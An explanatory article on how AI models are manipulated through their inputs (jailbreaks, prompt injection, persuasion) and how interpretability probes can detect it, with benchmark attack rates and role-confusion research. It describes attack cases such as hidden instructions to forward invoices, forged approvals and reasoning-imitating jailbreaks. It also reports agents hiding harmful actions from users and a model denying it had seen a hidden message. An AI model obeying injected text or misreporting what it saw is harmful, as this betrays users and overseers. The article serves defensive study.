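# Manipulation of AI Models Through Their Inputs, and Its Detection With Interpretability Tools

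## Manipulation through inputs and what can be measured inside a model

A language model is a program that continues text. Chat assistants run on such models, and so do agents, which read web pages, emails and files, then send messages, edit code and make purchases. The text these systems read affects what they do, so anyone who can supply that text can influence them. Manipulation through inputs is the use of text to move a model away from what its legitimate instructions call for, by means those instructions do not allow. One example is a request worded to get past a refusal. Another is a line hidden in a CV that tells a recruiter's screening system to approve the candidate. David C uses this example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* to explain the problem to security professionals for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

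Most filters against such text examine the text itself. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, makes it possible to examine the model as well. A model computes a very large number of intermediate values while it reads, and researchers have built detectors that search those values for signs of manipulation, sometimes before the model has written anything.

### Whose instructions count

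AI developers have written down whose instructions a model should follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks the sources of instructions. The document's own fixed rules come first, followed in order by messages from OpenAI, the application's developer and the user, and then by soft defaults. Web pages, files and other tool output have no authority unless someone higher in the ranking delegates some to them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the word "principals" for the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to. These are standards for judging a model's conduct, and OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully meet its own.

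Delegation makes the definition hard to apply. Suppose a user tells a coding agent to install a program by following its README, the file that describes a software project. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) observes that agents with wide permissions often take the commands they run from installation documents. An agent that runs the README's installation commands is following a stranger's instructions, but it has not been manipulated, because the user asked it to follow them. If the README also requests a copy of the user's private keys, the user's instruction does not cover that request. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) states that the user's task and the governing policy still limit any authority the user delegates.

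Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, turn this limit into a formula. They call an action *a* the result of an indirect prompt injection when

*s* ∉ *S*<sub>auth</sub> and *H*(*a*, *history*, *o*) = 0.

Here *s* is the source of the instruction that caused the action, *S*<sub>auth</sub> is the set of authenticated sources, and *o* is the objective in the user's request. *H* is an idealised judge that returns 1 if the action serves that objective, given the steps so far, and 0 otherwise. A recipe site that tells a cooking agent to bake at 350°F is not in *S*<sub>auth</sub>, but baking serves the objective, so the instruction passes.

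The formula misses a violation in Siu and colleagues' own harder example, where the recipe page also tells the agent which of the user's payment methods to use. They call this a violation because only the user should choose, yet they grant that paying serves the objective of buying ingredients. *H* therefore equals 1, and the formula allows the instruction. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) offers a finer test, under which outside content is an injection if it is an attempt to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. The recipe site has authority over the oven temperature but not the payment, so this test catches the payment instruction.

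This test also catches attacks that contain no command. In one case, an agent settles a refund dispute, and the user has told it to base the amount on the platform's order record. The record supports a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence cites an invented policy that would raise it to $1,074.99. An agent that accepts this evidence still carries out its assigned task but sets the refund too high.

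### Arguments, false claims and tone

A user can also change a model's answer with a true argument. Correcting the model's date for a battle by pointing to a good source is legitimate, since an instruction to answer truthfully allows the model to change its answer in response to evidence. But under OpenAI's document, models should not let lower-ranking text alter their interpretation of higher-ranking rules, whether that text is a command, a moral appeal or a logical argument. Anthropic wants Claude to refrain from undermining human oversight even when Claude is confident in reasoning that points the other way, because the model's values or ethical reasoning may be flawed, and a safeguard against such flaws would be worthless if the flawed reasoning could switch it off. By these standards, a sound argument can still be manipulative if it leads the model to abandon a rule that the developer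 deliberately closed to argument.

Whether a text is manipulative can also depend on a fact that appears nowhere in the text. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) describe an email whose sender requests a travel refund and claims that the head of department has approved it. An agent with authority to pay approved refunds should pay if the approval is real, but the same email is an attack if the sender made the approval up. Rejecting all such claims would block honest requests, and accepting them all would let forgeries through. Zhang and colleagues classify a lie as misinformation when the source has authority over the matter it lies about. For example, if the user asks only for the buyer's stated reason for wanting a refund, a buyer who lies about the damage has misinformed the agent without injecting anything.

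The tone of a web page can influence a model more subtly. Suppose a user asks about a new phone and the agent relies mainly on a gushing review, so its answer is warmer than it would have been with a dry data sheet. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a useful distinction, although it concerns steering by users and developers: context may implicitly change tone and style, but only an explicit instruction should override truthfulness and objectivity. A livelier style alone doesn't fall under the definition, because it doesn't depart from what the user asked for. If the same warmth turns a mixed verdict into a recommendation, the answer does fall under the definition, because the model is no longer objective and the review's enthusiasm doesn't justify that. Some answers will fall between these two cases.

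An input can manipulate a model even if its author meant no harm. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) scanned two million READMEs on GitHub, the code-hosting site, for hidden snippets that could steer an agent. Its classifier counted these snippets whatever their authors intended, and separately recorded whether each looked malicious, self-serving, hostile to AI or merely operational. Of 127,995 distinct hidden snippets, 1,528 qualified, a little over one per cent.

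### Jailbreaks, injections, persuasion and drift

In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives help it should refuse to everyone. Siu and colleagues write *O* for the set of objectives a model may ever pursue, and a jailbreak's objective lies outside *O*. Direct prompt injection also comes from the user, but the request would be acceptable in another setting and here conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction. Siu and colleagues give the example of a customer who tries to make a service agent explain a pricing algorithm that its operator told it to keep secret. An internal auditor might legitimately ask the same question.

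In indirect prompt injection, an attacker targets the user through text in something the agent reads on the user's behalf, such as an email or a search result. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the failure as a mismatch of authority, because authority over a web page's content does not give its author the right to redefine the user's task.

Researchers use the term "prompt injection" inconsistently, so results reported under that name may concern different attacks. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply "direct prompt injection" to any malicious instruction in the user's prompt, which includes many jailbreaks. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) count a jailbreak as an injection only if it imitates a more privileged source.

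Persuasion uses reasons, appeals and pressure, and doesn't need a disguise or a command. In gradual drift, each turn of a long conversation changes the model's behaviour slightly, with no single decisive message, until the model gives a reply it would not have given at the start. Either can be harmless, as the corrected date shows, but becomes manipulation when it leads the model to do something its instructions don't allow.

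Unlike input manipulation, tampering changes the model itself, and the change persists across later conversations. An attacker can tamper with a model by editing its weights (the numbers set during training and fixed during use) or by planting examples in its training data. Siu and colleagues leave such attacks out of their framework. To detect input manipulation, an observer can compare how the same network processes the clean and manipulated text, but tampering can shift the baseline for that comparison.

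### One stream of tokens

A model receives instructions and information in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The application builds this sequence by joining its own instructions, the user's message, any retrieved pages and the model's earlier replies. Tags divide the sequence into roles: system, user, tool, the model's reasoning and the model's answer. According to Ye and colleagues, the tags should convey that user text needs a response and may be hostile, that the model should trust its own reasoning and act on it, and that it should use tool output as information but never follow instructions in it.

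The application chooses the tags, and a tag may not match who wrote the text it labels. According to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code puts a project's instruction file in a user message, while the project's code reaches the model as tool output. The instruction file is therefore labeled as the user's text even when someone else wrote it.

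Nothing in the model enforces these boundaries either. David C points out that a programmer can separate data from commands in a database so that the engine never executes the data. A language model only predicts the next token in a sequence. It learned in training to give the tags some weight, but text that merely sounds like a trusted role can take on that role's authority. Ye and colleagues call this failure role confusion.

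Inside the model, each token becomes a list of numbers, its *activation*, typically thousands of numbers long. The list passes through a stack of *layers*. Each layer reads it, computes an update and adds the update to what was there:

new activation = old activation + update.

Each token has a list of numbers, which researchers call the *residual stream* because every layer adds to it. In the early layers, it mostly reflects the token's identity. In later layers, it also carries information about context. The last token's final activation determines the model's prediction of the next token.

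Part of each update comes from *attention*, which brings in information from earlier tokens. Each layer contains many attention heads. A head divides a total weight of 1 among the current token and those before it, then adds a mixture of their contents in those proportions. If a head at the end of the prompt puts 0.7 of its weight on the user's request, 0.2 on an email and 0.1 on everything else, its output draws mainly on the request. In a standard transformer, the design behind most current language models, the content of one token reaches another only through attention. A sentence in an email can therefore affect the reply only if later tokens attend to it, or attend to other tokens that have already done so.

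### A probe by hand, and a way to score it

A *probe* is a small classifier that estimates one property from an activation. The linear kind multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant, the bias. Take a toy activation with three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and a probe with weights (1, −0.5, 2) and bias −2.5:

score = (2 × 1) + (−1 × −0.5) + (0.5 × 2) − 2.5 = 2 + 0.5 + 1 − 2.5 = 1.0

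The logistic function, 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−score</sup>), converts the score into a probability, here about 0.73. If the third number in the activation were −0.5, the score would be −1.0 and the probability about 0.27.

To train the probe, a researcher collects texts with known labels, such as "contains an injected instruction" and "contains none", records the model's activations at a chosen layer and token, and fits the probe's weights and bias so that its scores separate the two groups. This doesn't change the language model. The probe estimates whatever distinguished the two groups, which may not be the property the researcher had in mind. For example, if all the injected texts were also longer, the probe could separate the groups by length alone. The figure of 0.73 can be read as a probability only for inputs that resemble the examples.

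The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the chance that it scores a random attack above a random benign input. Suppose three attacks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three benign inputs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the nine pairs of an attack and a benign input, the attack scores higher in all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

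In use, the detector also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. At 0.5, it catches two of the three attacks and flags one of the three benign inputs, a false positive rate of 33%. At 0.65, it catches the same two attacks and raises no false alarms. The AUROC is 0.89 either way because it measures how well the detector ranks attacks above benign inputs, regardless of the threshold.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause. In one version the clause claimed that the email assistant had authority to act, and in the other it made a neutral request. Two classifiers that read only text, Meta's Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, distinguished the versions with AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. At 0.43, Prompt Guard gave the neutral email the higher score slightly more often than not. Neither classifier was given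 the user's request, which determined whether the assistant had permission to reply.

### Four states of an attack

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, point out that prompt injection detectors do not all measure the same thing. A detector may measure whether the text contains an attack, whether the model represents it as an attack, whether the attack is influencing the reply, or whether the reply carries it out.

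Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a supplier's message about late deliveries. At the foot of the message, a sentence in white type on a white background, invisible to the user, instructs AI systems to forward the user's recent invoices to an outside address. *Exposure* begins when the mail tool returns the message and the hidden sentence enters the model's token stream like any other text. Exposure depends only on the input, regardless of how the model interprets or responds to the sentence.

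*Recognition* means that the model internally represents the sentence as suspicious or as an attack. Sometimes the reply shows this. In one of Gupta and Tembey's examples, a model asked to summarise a conversation described the embedded request as a jailbreak attempt. But the model could also recognise the attack and write an ordinary summary that doesn't mention it, and then the only evidence would be in its activations.

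*Influence* means that the hidden sentence is shaping the model's upcoming response. At the end of the prompt, the model uses the forwarding instruction to select the first words of its reply and begins to form a plan to look for invoices. *Compromise* follows when the model issues the command that forwards them. Gupta and Tembey count an attack as successful only if the response materially does what the attacker wanted, so a model that quotes, translates or warns about the instruction has not been compromised.

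These states need not occur in order. The model can recognise the sentence and ignore it. It can also be influenced by text it never recognises as suspicious, which is more likely when the text resembles ordinary business, such as a false account number. Recognition and compromise can occur together if the model recognises the danger and complies anyway. The model may also begin to plan the forwarding and then abandon the plan while it reasons, so that influence ends without compromise. A defender who wants to quarantine the email needs to detect exposure, while one who wants to allow the summary and stop only the theft needs to detect influence before the model issues the command.

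### The argument for detection

Many detectors that read internal states rely, as Gupta and Tembey put it, on the thesis that an injected instruction detectably changes the model's computation before the model responds. A more general argument uses that thesis and several others to conclude that a defender with access to a model's activations can detect manipulation by injection, jailbreak or persuasion, including attacks that nobody has seen before. This conclusion follows from five premises.

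1. Manipulation changes the model's computation. Any change of wording alters some activations, so the premise has to mean more than that: part of the change must come from the manipulation itself and not from the topic, length or style of the text that carries it.
2. The change is similar across attacks. A fake system message, a forged approval and a patient argument over forty turns must leave something in common. Otherwise each kind of attack needs its own detector, and new kinds get through.
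3. Simple tools can read the change. A linear probe, or a tally of where attention goes, must be enough to pick it out from everything else the activations carry.
4. Benign inputs do not produce it. A README full of legitimate commands, a security lecture that quotes an attack and a user with a good argument must all leave the detector quiet.
5. The first four premises still hold when attackers adapt. Someone who knows about the detector, or who simply keeps whatever gets past it, must be unable to find text that manipulates the model without leaving the trace.

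## How often current models are manipulated

Developers and security firms publish attack success rates for many leading models. For indirect prompt injection, the rates they reported in 2026 range from zero to more than half. They vary partly because the models differ and partly because the tests differ in who attacks, how many tries the attacker gets and what counts as success. A detector can only prevent attacks that would otherwise succeed, so these rates also limit how much it can help.

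### How AgentDojo scores an agent

*AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, puts an agent in a simulated workplace and gives it working tools. The four settings are an office suite with email, a calendar and files; a bank; a travel booking service; and the chat application Slack. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases.

Each test case pairs a user task with an injected task. The user might ask the agent to summarise unread emails and forward the summary to a team lead, while one of those emails contains an instruction to send the user's calendar to an outside server. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the benchmark places such instructions within realistic content, where an outsider could have written them, rather than just at the end of a tool's output.

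Once the agent finishes, a program rather than a language model grades the outcome. The program checks the state of the simulated workplace, for example whether an email was sent or money moved. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) describes it as also checking the record of the agent's tool calls. AgentDojo also gives the agent each injected task as an ordinary user request. If an agent can't export a calendar even when its own user asks, its failure to do so for an attacker isn't evidence of resistance.

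The benchmark's two main scores are utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes, and the attack success rate, the share of injected tasks that it completes. An agent that never opens an email can score zero on both. Suppose an undefended agent completes 80 of 100 user tasks and 10 of 100 injected ones, and a filter reduces these to 50 and 2. The filter stops eight attacks, but the agent completes thirty fewer user tasks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the attacks would have done.

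*StepGuard* (2026), which tests a guard model that checks tool calls before they run, measures both scores. It also uses AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which some third-party instructions are helpful, so an agent can't do well by ignoring every instruction it finds in outside content. Similarly, a coding agent needs to follow a program's README to install it.

Debenedetti and colleagues described the attacks in the first version as relatively simple. A low success rate for those attacks does not measure how well the agent would resist a person who studies it and keeps trying.

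### A competition with 464 attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a three-week public competition in which people repeatedly tried to manipulate AI models. The security firm Gray Swan ran the competition with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Competing for a share of $40,000, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models.

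Each scenario began partway through a conversation and let the attacker fill one slot in an email, a file or a web page. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker wants the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Participants saw the conversation and knew which action they had to cause. They could also see how the agent responded to their text and revise it before submitting it for judging.

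In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user concealed it. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the reply. Dziemian and colleagues calculated success rates from all attempts, including those that participants never submitted. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 8.5% of about 19,600. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time on agents with specialised tools, such as those for shopping or health records, compared with 3.1% on agents that operate a screen and 2.5% on coding agents.

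Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on vulnerability to a single-turn attack, because real attackers rarely see the conversation. But the rates count only attempts in which the reply also hid the action, so a user who wants to know how often the action would happen needs a higher figure. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply, which gives the 8.5%.

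A model can also be vulnerable in many scenarios even when few attempts succeed. In the final results, participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts throughout, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

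### Injection rates for newer models

The models in that competition date from 2025. Gray Swan has since built a benchmark from attacks that participants wrote. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results for a version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan chose attacks that worked on several models. In each one, the attacker tries to make the agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending money. The table shows the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts.

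| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others fell between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 failed mostly in agents that operate a graphical interface, where the rate at 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and zero in tool use.

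Gray Swan ran these tests without Anthropic's safeguards against injection, but with classifiers that send some requests about biology and hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The older model answered in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs. This doesn't seem to explain the low rates, because Opus 4.8 failed once in 1,653 runs and Fable 5.1 itself failed four times in 5,471.

OpenAI uses a different attacker, a model called GPT-Red that it trained through self-play to find attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, while 3.77% of attempts succeeded in OpenAI's tests of indirect injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives robustness scores for the newer GPT-6 Sol that amount to failure rates of 0.01% for direct injection and 2.87%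 for indirect. Both models are far weaker against indirect injection, which arrives in text from outside, the kind of text agents handle most. These percentages can't be compared with Gray Swan's because the scenarios and attackers differ.

There is less evidence for Google's latest generation of models. PromptArmor's benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, tests agents on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, with attacks modelled on real ones. It describes itself as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it has a commercial interest in finding such attacks, but even one successful attack shows that the model isn't immune.

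### Jailbreak rates

Scoring a jailbreak requires judging whether the model's answer was harmful, which is harder than checking whether a payment went through. Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI systems, ran automated attacks on GPT-5.2 for about half an hour and published the results in *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment*. An attack succeeded if the model produced content its rules disallow. According to a summary by Plushcap, the success rate rose from a baseline of 4.3% to 61.0% with a method that rewrites single messages and to 78.5% with one that works over several turns.

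GPT-5.2 is several generations old, and developers say that newer models resist manipulation better. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer stretches of work. Anthropic found no jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1, which runs behind classifiers that block some dangerous requests. That finding depends on how thoroughly the testers searched, and it does not rule out less serious jailbreaks.

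Whether a jailbreak succeeded can depend on how success is defined, as in a June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5. A researcher claimed to have jailbroken the model. Anthropic replied, SecurityWeek reported, that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. Those remaining outputs would be successes under a test that counts every answer to a forbidden question, but might not be under one that counts only answers that help someone do harm.

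### Why rates per attempt mislead

A rate per attempt describes an attacker who tries once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. After 300 attempts it is about 95%.

Real attempts are not independent, partly because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the other half. The average is still 1%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts in a randomly chosen scenario now succeeds at least once with probability ½ × (1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>), or about 43%. In the extreme case, attacks always succeed in one scenario in a hundred and never in the rest. Making 100 attempts then gives the attacker the same 1% chance of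 success as making one.

Published figures show this effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards. The last column below applies the formula to the rate for one attempt.

| Model and test | 1 attempt | Measured after more attempts | If attempts were independent |
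|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |
| Opus 5, 2026 benchmark | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 5.8% |
| Fable 5, 2026 benchmark | 0.6% | 6.5% after 15 | 8.6% |

Attacks on Opus 4.6 reached a cumulative success rate of 78.6% after 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed that level by the eighth, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than the average suggests. In a constrained coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts.

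An attacker who reads each failed response and changes the text accordingly may have a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. A text that has worked once is also likely to work again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, at least half succeeded again on the Claude and GPT models. An attacker who has found one such text then has better odds than one in a hundred. Persistent human attackers therefore do far better than fixed benchmarks suggest, and Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that they broke every agent in an earlier Gray Swan competition.

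An attacker can also send one text to many targets. Anthropic gives the example of a single email sent to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 1%, the email compromises ten agents on average. The average is the same if all the agents run on the same model and respond to the email similarly, but then most such emails will compromise none of them and a few will compromise hundreds. Each repeated attempt on a single target gives someone another chance to notice the attack.

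### Incidents in 2026

In November 2026, a little over two hours after the launch of Claude Fable 5.2, a jailbreaker known as Pliny published the full hidden instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, puts their length at 953,659 characters, about thirty times the length of the system prompt Anthropic had published. They included the definitions of 128 tools. According to 凤凰网, Claude ignored forged messages that claimed to lift its safeguards. It also denied seeing a message that Pliny had hidden in a tag, but then revealed that it had seen it. A defender who relied on the model's own account would not have known that it had seen the hidden message.

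Researchers have caused more serious effects in products that people use. In June, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) described how the security company LayerX demonstrated that it could get several AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet, to reveal login details. We can't calculate a success rate from either case, because nobody outside the companies knows how many attempts failed.

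### Are stronger models harder to manipulate?

Attacks usually succeed less often against a developer's newer models, but general ability doesn't seem to be the main reason. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates in their competition with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions. More capable models were slightly more robust, but the correlation was weak (*r* = −0.31) and could easily have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, larger models were more robust, which could reflect either their ability or their training.

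Small models can also get better at resisting manipulation. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports this improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for quick, repetitive work. Developers train for this directly. In 2025, Google DeepMind described using an automated attacker to generate injections against Gemini, then training Gemini to ignore them and carry on with the user's request.

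Such training could teach a model to recognise the attacks it has seen or make it resistant to attacks in general, and a fixed benchmark can't easily distinguish the two. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. Anthropic's later card for Fable 5.1 describes a browser test that reused attacks first developed against Opus 4.7 on newer models. If the Opus 5 test worked the same way, its result shows that attacks developed against an older model had stopped working, and people who attacked Opus 5 directly might have found others that worked.

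In July, Opus 5's attack success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark was 2.0% at 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic reported a rate of 4.8% for Opus 5 on a version with nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks. The new scenarios may be harder, but the model had not changed, so much of its apparent improvement over Opus 4.8 depended on which attacks were in the set.

Attackers who adapt succeed even more often. VentureBeat reports that Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that refines its attacks as it goes, succeeded against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment on 7.03% of single attempts. That is a higher rate than the benchmark's attacks achieved in fifteen attempts, although the tasks differed. SecurityBrief UK reported in 2025 that Google found simple defences for Gemini sharply reduced the success of basic attacks but worked less well against adaptive ones.

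The competition also showed that a model can resist attacks written for another model. None of the benchmark attacks that had beaten the weaker model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. But the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. Attacks that beat a robust model are harder to find, but they are more likely to work on other models.

Progress against injection doesn't guarantee progress against other forms of manipulation. Anthropic rates Fable 5.1 as its most robust model on the Gray Swan benchmark, yet finds that the same underlying model is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it cannot verify. An attacker could exploit this by forging a department head's approval for a refund.

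## Why models obey text from the wrong source

Agents sometimes carry out commands they find in web pages, even though the application labels those pages as tool output. Ye and colleagues attribute this to role confusion, in which the model infers who is speaking mostly from how a text sounds and less from its role tag.

### Misjudging the source or ignoring the ranking

Developers train models to respect the ranking of sources, which researchers call the *instruction hierarchy*. Wallace and colleagues proposed this kind of training in 2024. Other researchers then moved instructions from one role to another and found that the model's output often stayed the same.

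The output alone can't explain such a failure, as Ye and colleagues point out. The model may represent the text's source incorrectly, or it may represent the source correctly and still disregard the ranking of sources. Ye and colleagues call the way a model represents a text's source its role perception, a term that doesn't imply awareness. If the model represents the source incorrectly, stricter rules about rank will not help much, because it will apply the rules for the wrong source.

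### How a role probe works

To measure role perception, a researcher might train a probe on ordinary conversations, with each token labelled by its role. But style is correlated with the tags in these conversations. User text sits inside user tags and sounds like questions and requests, while the model's reasoning sits inside reasoning tags and sounds like analysis. The probe could rely on either cue, and the researcher could not tell which from its scores.

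Ye and colleagues instead took 250 passages of web text unrelated to chat. They made five copies of each passage and wrapped each copy in the tags of a different role. Because the copies contain the same words, the probe can distinguish the roles only by how the tags affect the activations of the words between them. The researchers excluded the activations of the tags themselves and added filler text to even out the positions, because otherwise the probe could have learned where in the sequence each role tends to begin.

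For each token, the probe computes a score *z* for every role and converts the scores into probabilities:

*P*(*r* | *h*) = *e*<sup>*z*<sub>*r*</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *e*<sup>*z*<sub>*k*</sub></sup>

Here *h* is the token's activation at a chosen layer (usually a middle one), *r* is the role, and the sum runs over all the roles. A token's *userness* is *P*(user | *h*). Its *reasoning-ness*, which Ye and colleagues call CoTness after "chain of thought", is *P*(reasoning | *h*). If a token scores 2 for user, 0 for tool and −1 for each of the other three roles, its userness is *e*<sup>2</sup> / (*e*<sup>2</sup> + *e*<sup>0</sup> + 3*e*<sup>−1</sup>), or about 78%. The probabilities always add to 100%, even for a token that resembles none of the roles.

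Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it could also identify the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations, which were not in its training data.

### When tags and style disagree

The first experiment used a single conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85% reasoning-ness, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the model's answers. When Ye and colleagues removed every tag, the reasoning still averaged 83%, although the probe had learned only from the effects of tags and its scores should have become close to guesses. They then wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, which officially made the reasoning user text, but it still averaged 85% reasoning-ness and only 2% userness.

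They repeated the experiment with 200 conversations and four models. This time they moved text written by users into tool tags, which is roughly what happens when an attacker hides a user-like command in a web page.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | "Toolness" in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
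| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness fell by only 3 to 12 percentage points in the third column, whereas it would have dropped to nearly zero if the models had relied on the tags. The tool tags had even less effect on text in the style of the model's own answers, which kept 85% to 98% of its probability on the answer role.

Position seems to mark text as belonging to the system role, as style does for the other roles. On gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the sequence scored close to 100% for the system role, while a genuine system prompt that began at the hundredth token scored about 5%. This could help explain why models follow the end of a long system prompt less reliably. Ye and colleagues also tested 160 prompts in which the user's instruction contradicted the system's. The ratio of the two role scores predicted, with an AUROC of 0.74, which instruction the model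 would follow, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens.

The history of chat models suggests why style might matter so much. In an extended write-up, Ye and colleagues recall that early language models had no role tags. People typed "User:" and "Assistant:" into the prompt, and the model continued the dialogue because its training text contained similar ones. Developers later replaced these words with special tags. In normal use, tags and style agree, so a model that infers the role from style will usually be right, and training does little to correct the habit.

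### Role scores and attack success

To connect role perception with behaviour, Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 trials in which a gpt-oss-20b agent had to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to send a file of secrets to an outside server. The command always had the same wording, but the researchers surrounded it with one of 212 short frames, some of which only stated who was speaking. They measured the userness of the command itself, excluding the frame.

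Attack success rose from 2% in the group of trials with the lowest userness to 70% in the group with the highest. Frames that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% of userness scores. Such frames might succeed more often for some other reason, so Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that held the stated role constant. Userness still had a coefficient of 6.01 (standard error 1.30). By that estimate, a rise of ten percentage points in userness multiplies the odds of success by *e*<sup>0.6</sup>, or about 1.8.

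In the chat trials, the researchers used an attack they had devised, in which the attacker's text imitates the model's reasoning. A model is supposed to act on conclusions it has already reached, so it gives unusual authority to text that passes for its own reasoning. Six OpenAI models that had complied with at most 4% of a set of harmful requests complied with about 60% under this attack. The attack succeeded about as often with an absurd justification as with a plausible one, which suggests that the models did not weigh the argument as they would a user's.

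Ye and colleagues made two versions of the attack for each of 313 requests, one in the style of the model's reasoning and one rephrased in ordinary language. Over the 626 trials on gpt-oss-20b, the attack's success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest reasoning-ness to 90% in the group with the highest.

Models can confuse roles even without an attacker. According to Ye and colleagues, Claude models sometimes write text that sounds like a user's command, then treat it as a real instruction in a later turn. An agent that needs a person's permission to act could mistake its own text for that permission.

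### What the probe measures

Ye and colleagues conclude that a model has one internal feature for "this is my reasoning", which both tags and style activate. The probe results fit this, but they also fit a model that represents tags and style separately. For example, if an activation had only two numbers, a user tag might add (1, 0) to it and a user-like style might add (3, 2). A probe trained on tags would read only the first number, because tags never change the second, so style would raise the probe's score three times as much as a real tag. But a later layer could still recover the tag by subtracting 1.5 times the second number from the first, which gives 1 for the tag and 0 for the style. Ye and colleagues allow for this in a footnote, saying the two are the same only "up to overlapping linear projections".

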